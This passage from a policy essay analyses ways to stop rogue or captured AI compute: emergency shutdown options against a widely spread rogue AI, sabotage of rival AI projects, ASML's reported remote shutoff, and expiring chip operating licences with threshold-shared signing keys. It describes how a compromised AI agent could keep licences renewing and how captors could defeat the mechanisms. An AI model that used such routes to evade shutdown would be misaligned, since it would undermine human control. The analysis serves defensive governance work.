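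Many participants in the exercise thought present capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as widely as the scenario assumed. They prioritised rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. The exercise can't prove that a response would fail, because the organisers decided how far the AI had already spread. It is better evidence of how long officials might argue over who was responsible.

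Vermeer, one of the exercise's authors, examined three drastic technical options in a separate RAND paper that year: an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system. He found serious problems with all three.

An electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics over a wide area, but its effect on any particular data centre would be uncertain. It would also damage the power supplies that hospitals, water systems and everyone else depend on, and the country below might mistake the explosion for a nuclear attack. The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down would require governments and companies worldwide to cooperate, and losing communications would make their own response harder. Specialised AI tools could do less collateral damage, but their makers would have to trust them to spread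 through other people's computers without creating a new problem.

The first two options have an enormous C and a low or unknown s, so the threshold for using them would be very high. If the measure did as much harm as the AI and worked one time in five, officials would need to be at least 83% sure that the threat was real, and to know that nothing milder could work. They would probably never be that sure in a crisis where nobody could agree who was attacking.

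### Whether states could halt a rival's AI

Governments might also try to stop an AI project that its owners want to keep running. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the project was about to give the rival overwhelming power. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and they think the threat of it could deter every side from racing for dominance.

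The argument relies on large AI projects being hard to hide and easy to damage. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city shows up in satellite images, and thousands of people may know something about the work inside. The Gulf strikes support the claim that such projects are easy to damage, since a state used fairly cheap drones to put several commercial data centres out of action.

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction worked because each side knew that the other could still destroy it after suffering a first strike. A state planning to sabotage a rival's AI project can't be nearly as confident of success. It has to find the right sites, and it may not know when the rival is close to a decisive advance, because satellites can't detect a better training method. The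 rival can also spread the work across more sites, protect them better and keep copies of the weights.

Even a successful attack would probably only cause a delay. Amazon's other cloud regions kept operating after the Gulf strikes, and the Dutch delayed Japan's use of East Indies oil by about a year at most of the sites where their demolitions succeeded. A few months' delay could still matter if the two sides used it to negotiate. But the victim might instead retaliate, or hurry to finish its next project in secret before another attack.

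*Superintelligence Strategy* has a reasonable answer to some of this. A deterrent does not have to work every time, and a government that has spent hundreds of billions on a project may be unwilling to risk even a one-in-three chance of losing it. The threat of sabotage could therefore plausibly slow some projects. It is much less plausible that sabotage could reliably stop them, particularly once the trained model exists and its owner can store it in many places.

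## Disabling chips and chip-making machines from a distance

If China invaded Taiwan, ASML and TSMC could reportedly disable the machines that make the world's most advanced chips. ASML is the Dutch firm that builds the machines, and TSMC is the Taiwanese chipmaker that has bought the most of them. This is the closest the chip industry has come to armies' plans to demolish bridges and refineries. Researchers have also proposed AI chips that would stop working unless somebody kept renewing their permission to run.

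### ASML's remote shutoff

Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), citing anonymous sources, reports that American officials had privately told Dutch and Taiwanese officials they were worried about an attack on Taiwan. When the Dutch government met ASML to discuss the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable the chip-making machines remotely.

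TechCentral, which published the full report, adds that the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion. The shutoff applies to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the smallest transistors on a chip. Each is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million. They need regular servicing and updates, which give ASML the access it would use to switch them off.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and none of them appears to have confirmed the plan since. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable" because it depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software.

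Nobody has said publicly who would give the order either. ASML has the remote access, the Dutch government regulates ASML, and TSMC owns the machines. Taiwan's government would probably know most about an invasion, and the US government raised the problem. Unless they have settled this privately, each could reasonably expect another to decide. It is also unclear whether ASML could undo the shutoff. This matters because Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, so a false alarm would interrupt the supply to everyone.

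A remote switch also needs a working connection. An invader might cut Taiwan's undersea cables early, and whoever seized the machines could unplug them from the network. ASML might therefore have to send the signal before the invasion began, when it would have the least evidence that one was coming.

The machines' need for servicing may matter more than the remote switch. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Stopping them this way requires no decision in the middle of a crisis, and no signal that captors could block by cutting a cable. It is slower than the switch, though, and nobody has published an estimate of how long the machines would last. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself, so captors who kept its engineers and its stock of parts could probably run some machines for a while and strip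 others for parts.

The Japanese faced a similar problem at Balikpapan in 1942, but they could take pumps and instruments from their own oil industry. China had no EUV industry to draw on in 2024, when ASML was the only company making EUV machines. ASML may not remain the only one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, although it had not yet produced working chips.

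### The proposal to destroy Taiwan's chip plants

Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued in *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, that the United States and Taiwan should plan to make the island not worth seizing, above all by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. Chinese industry relies on TSMC's chips, so China would suffer a heavy economic loss even if the invasion succeeded. The threat would also work without an American promise to fight. To make it believable, McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would automatically destroy the plants once an invasion was certain, along with plans to evacuate the engineers.

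Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of blowing up TSMC's plants. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that this was unnecessary because TSMC could not produce chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, an American congressman, mentioned the proposal at a conference but said he was not promoting it. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that his forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwan's facilities.

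Chen's objection seems right. If a captured plant soon stops for lack of parts, destroying it denies the attacker little more and deprives Taiwan of its most important industry. The threat might not deter China, which claimed the island long before TSMC existed. Dutch demolition preparations in the East Indies did not deter Japan. An automatic mechanism would also need a definition of invasion that covers a blockade or a landing on an outlying island. As the Belgians discovered in 1940, an attacker can easily avoid the events that planners expect.

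The suggestion about the engineers is better. Evacuating them would slow a captor down and would leave the plants standing.

### How an operating licence works

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would not run without valid authorisation. According to Axios, versions of the technology already existed, but the think tank thought they needed hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The think tank also wanted the countries with access to such chips to coordinate so that every leading AI chip would have the mechanism.

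*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) worked out a design in more detail. An operating licence of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and a secure component, which checks at start-up that the chip's basic software (its firmware) is genuine. The component also holds the issuer's public key.
2. The issuer, for instance a regulator, writes a licence that names one chip and states how much it may do. The issuer signs the licence with a private key, which never leaves its own premises.
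3. The chip checks that the licence carries its own number and that the signature matches the public key. If both are correct, it runs.
4. The chip counts its own use. Before the allowance runs out, the operator asks the issuer for another licence.
5. If no new licence arrives, the chip stops.

Captors who take a chip apart and read its public key still can't sign their own licence, because a public key can only be used to check signatures.

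The 2024 design measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. At two billion cycles a second, 30 days of continuous running comes to about 5.2 million billion cycles. But a chip uses none of its allowance while switched off, so captors could spread those 30 days over several months. Preventing this also requires an expiry date and a clock that the captors cannot turn back.

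In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip whose licence expires may keep running at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely, which would do less harm to a customer whose licence lapsed by mistake. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows chips to check in digitally or through people, so a site without a network connection could receive its licences by hand.

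ASML has to get a message through to stop a machine, whereas a licensed chip eventually stops if messages no longer reach it. Captors who isolate a data centre therefore block a switch like ASML's but trigger the shutdown of licensed chips. An accident that breaks the link also stops the chips, so licensing makes a shutdown less likely to fail when it is needed but more likely to happen by mistake.

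A compromised AI system, by contrast, may leave the link to the licence issuer intact. If the data centre's software requests licences automatically, an agent that has taken over that software can keep requesting them, and the chips will run until the issuer notices something wrong. Renewal therefore has to depend on evidence from outside the data centre's computers, such as a call to a named person.

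### A 30-day licence and a one-day licence

The length of the licence determines how long captors can use the chips. If they seize a data centre just after a renewal and the issuer refuses any further renewals, a 30-day licence gives them 30 days of computing and a one-day licence gives them one day.

Shorter licences cause honest customers more disruption when the issuer can't renew them. Suppose a fault stops all renewals for three days, and customers' licences expire at evenly spread times. With 30-day licences, about a tenth of customers lose access during the fault, for a day and a half on average. With one-day licences, all of them lose access, for an average of two and a half days.

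Customers can protect themselves by renewing early. The table compares the options.

| Licence | Longest time captors can run the chips | Longest issuer failure that stops nobody | Effect of a three-day issuer failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, renewed at expiry | 30 days | None | 10% of customers stop, for 1.5 days on average |
| 30 days, renewed daily | 30 days | 29 days | Nobody stops |
| One day, renewed at expiry | One day | None | Everyone stops, for 2.5 days on average |
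| One day, renewed hourly | One day | 23 hours | Everyone stops, for about two days |

Early renewal makes the 30-day licence very reliable because the time left on it carries a customer through a fault. Captors would get that remaining time too, so no renewal schedule can give customers a month's reserve while limiting captors to a day.

The better licence length depends on how often captures and issuer failures occur. In an invented example, a data centre has a 0.1% chance of capture in a year, its licence issuer has a 5% chance of a three-day failure in a year, and customers renew at expiry. Moving from 30-day to one-day licences would reduce captors' computing time by an average of 14.5 days per capture, but add an average of about 2.35 days of outage per issuer failure. On these figures, the shorter licence is worthwhile if a day of use by captors does more than about eight times the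 harm of a day's outage. That is plausible for a site that runs a leading model with strong hacking skills, but not for one that renders films.

If an issuer used long licences in quiet times and switched to short ones when a threat appeared, each chip would keep its long licence until that licence expired. Moving every chip to the shorter term could take up to 30 days if the long licences lasted 30 days, or a week if they lasted seven days.

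Even a one-day licence expires too late to protect the model itself, because captors can copy the weights in under half an hour. The owner still has to delete the encryption key.

### Nvidia, China and Congress

As of December 2026, operating licences for AI chips remain a proposal. Governments and companies have been arguing mainly about a milder measure that would check where chips are but could not disable them.

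Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who once designed chips, planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for keeping unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored and which reached Congress in May 2025, left out the rules on blocking startup. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed measures such as throttling until after a feasibility study.

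That clause would be awkward to apply to operating licences, since a chip that stops because the issuer's computers are down has stopped without any process. A later law would have to specify whether a lapsed licence counts as disabling the chip.

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its products had any hidden means of remote control and added that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). At about the same time, a White House official confirmed that the United States was exploring changes to chips that would make them easier to locate.

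Nvidia's argument is strong against a secret switch, because an attacker may discover it and customers can't defend against one they don't know about. The argument is weaker against an operating licence, which customers would know about and outside experts could test. It still partly applies, because a mechanism that can stop thousands of chips is an attractive target even when it is publicly known.

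Nvidia's position on chip tracking has changed considerably. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described the company's location check as an optional software update. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, was still calling compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

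On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies renting out its chips outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre chips and supplies records for government audits. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out that the tool is not a remote shutdown system, and that Nvidia gave no starting date.

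Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The same day, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The sponsors needed only his approval by then, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the three is the Chip Security Act, so compulsory location checks will probably become law soon. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

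The act would accept inspections, statements from companies, or a signal that a chip sends when it comes online. One way to check such a signal is to time it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a message goes from a server to a chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This should help against smuggling, but it would not reveal a captured data centre, because the chips there have not moved.

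Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. If that were the only check, captors could keep the chips running by never restarting them. To deal with capture, a bill would have to require licences that expire while the chips are in use.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the objection that foreign buyers may abandon American chips if they distrust the tracking. This objection applies more strongly to a licence, which could shut down a customer's business as well as report its location. If enough buyers switched to chips without licences, the issuer would lose the control the scheme was meant to provide.

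### Tampering, old chips and stolen keys

Captors who hold the building have physical access to the chips and can attack the mechanism directly. The 2024 design compares several clocks inside the chip to detect interference with the count, but no commercial chip is likely to resist a well-equipped laboratory forever. How quickly the captors can unlock the chips depends on whether they have to repeat the attack on each one. If each chip takes ten hours of skilled work, 100,000 chips would take a million hours, or about a year for 500 engineers. If the captors find a software flaw that switches off the check, they might unlock every chip within a day.

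Chips already in use are a larger gap. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* aimed for a system that manufacturers could deploy within a year, ideally as a firmware update to chips they had already sold. But a buyer who plans to divert the chips has good reason not to install the update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* assumes manufacturers would have to build the capability into future chips, probably because a law or treaty required it.

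The gap would shrink as new chips replaced old ones. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would make up at most an eighth of the total after three years. That eighth would still equal the world's total at the start, and running a stolen model takes much less computing power than training one. Licences would therefore restrict the training of new models sooner than the use of existing ones.

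The signing key is the most dangerous weakness. Anyone who steals it can license any chip for as long as he likes, because the chips will accept his licences as real. The manufacturer could issue an update to replace the stolen key, but captors would refuse to install it. The theft might also go unnoticed for years, as happened when the Walker ring sold American naval keys to Moscow.

Someone who destroys the licence issuer's key, or breaks into the issuer and blocks renewals, can stop uncaptured chips in hospitals and power companies. German precautions at Remagen helped the enemy because officers kept following them after the danger had changed, and licences could fail in a similar way. In a major cyberattack, the issuer's computers might go down just when defenders most needed their own AI systems. A backup issuer at another site would help, provided it ran different software.

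### Sharing the signing key

If one government held the signing key, every customer abroad would depend on that government. Its officials could let a foreign company's licences lapse during a trade dispute, and the company would have no quick remedy. A foreign hospital or ministry could object, much as West Germans objected to American control of nuclear mines on their soil. The arrangement would also have to last as long as the chips did, through several changes of government.

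Five holders could share the signing key so that any three of them could together sign a licence. The key to an archive of model weights might be shared in the same way. The holders might be the manufacturer and the governments of four countries that make or use the chips. A thief would have to steal from three holders. No single government could stop another country's chips by refusing to sign, or secretly keep captors supplied with licences.

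Sharing control over licences slows renewal, because several holders have to respond each time. Suppose each holder answers within an hour 90% of the time, and their delays are independent. A rule requiring three of five holders would then produce a licence within the hour about 99% of the time. With daily renewals, it would be late about three times a year. A four-of-five rule would be late about 30 times a year, and a rule requiring all five would be late on about two days in every five. The holders could issue 30-hour licences and still renew them daily, which would give slow holders six more hours to respond but also give captors up to six more hours.

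The rule also determines how many holders must refuse to sign in order to stop a chip. Under three-of-five, three must refuse. If they take two days to agree that a data centre has been captured, its captors can use the chips for those two days plus whatever time remains on the last licence. Under four-of-five, any two can stop a chip, which is faster but makes it easier to stop chips for political reasons.

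A three-of-five rule seems better for ordinary commercial chips, where needless stoppages would be the more common problem. For the few sites that run the most dangerous models, four-of-five with a short licence may be worth the inconvenience. The holders could also agree in advance to stop signing for a site as soon as its owner reports a capture through a channel they have already tested. That would avoid most of the two days of argument. The holders would still need to verify the report, because a forged one could shut down a working data centre.
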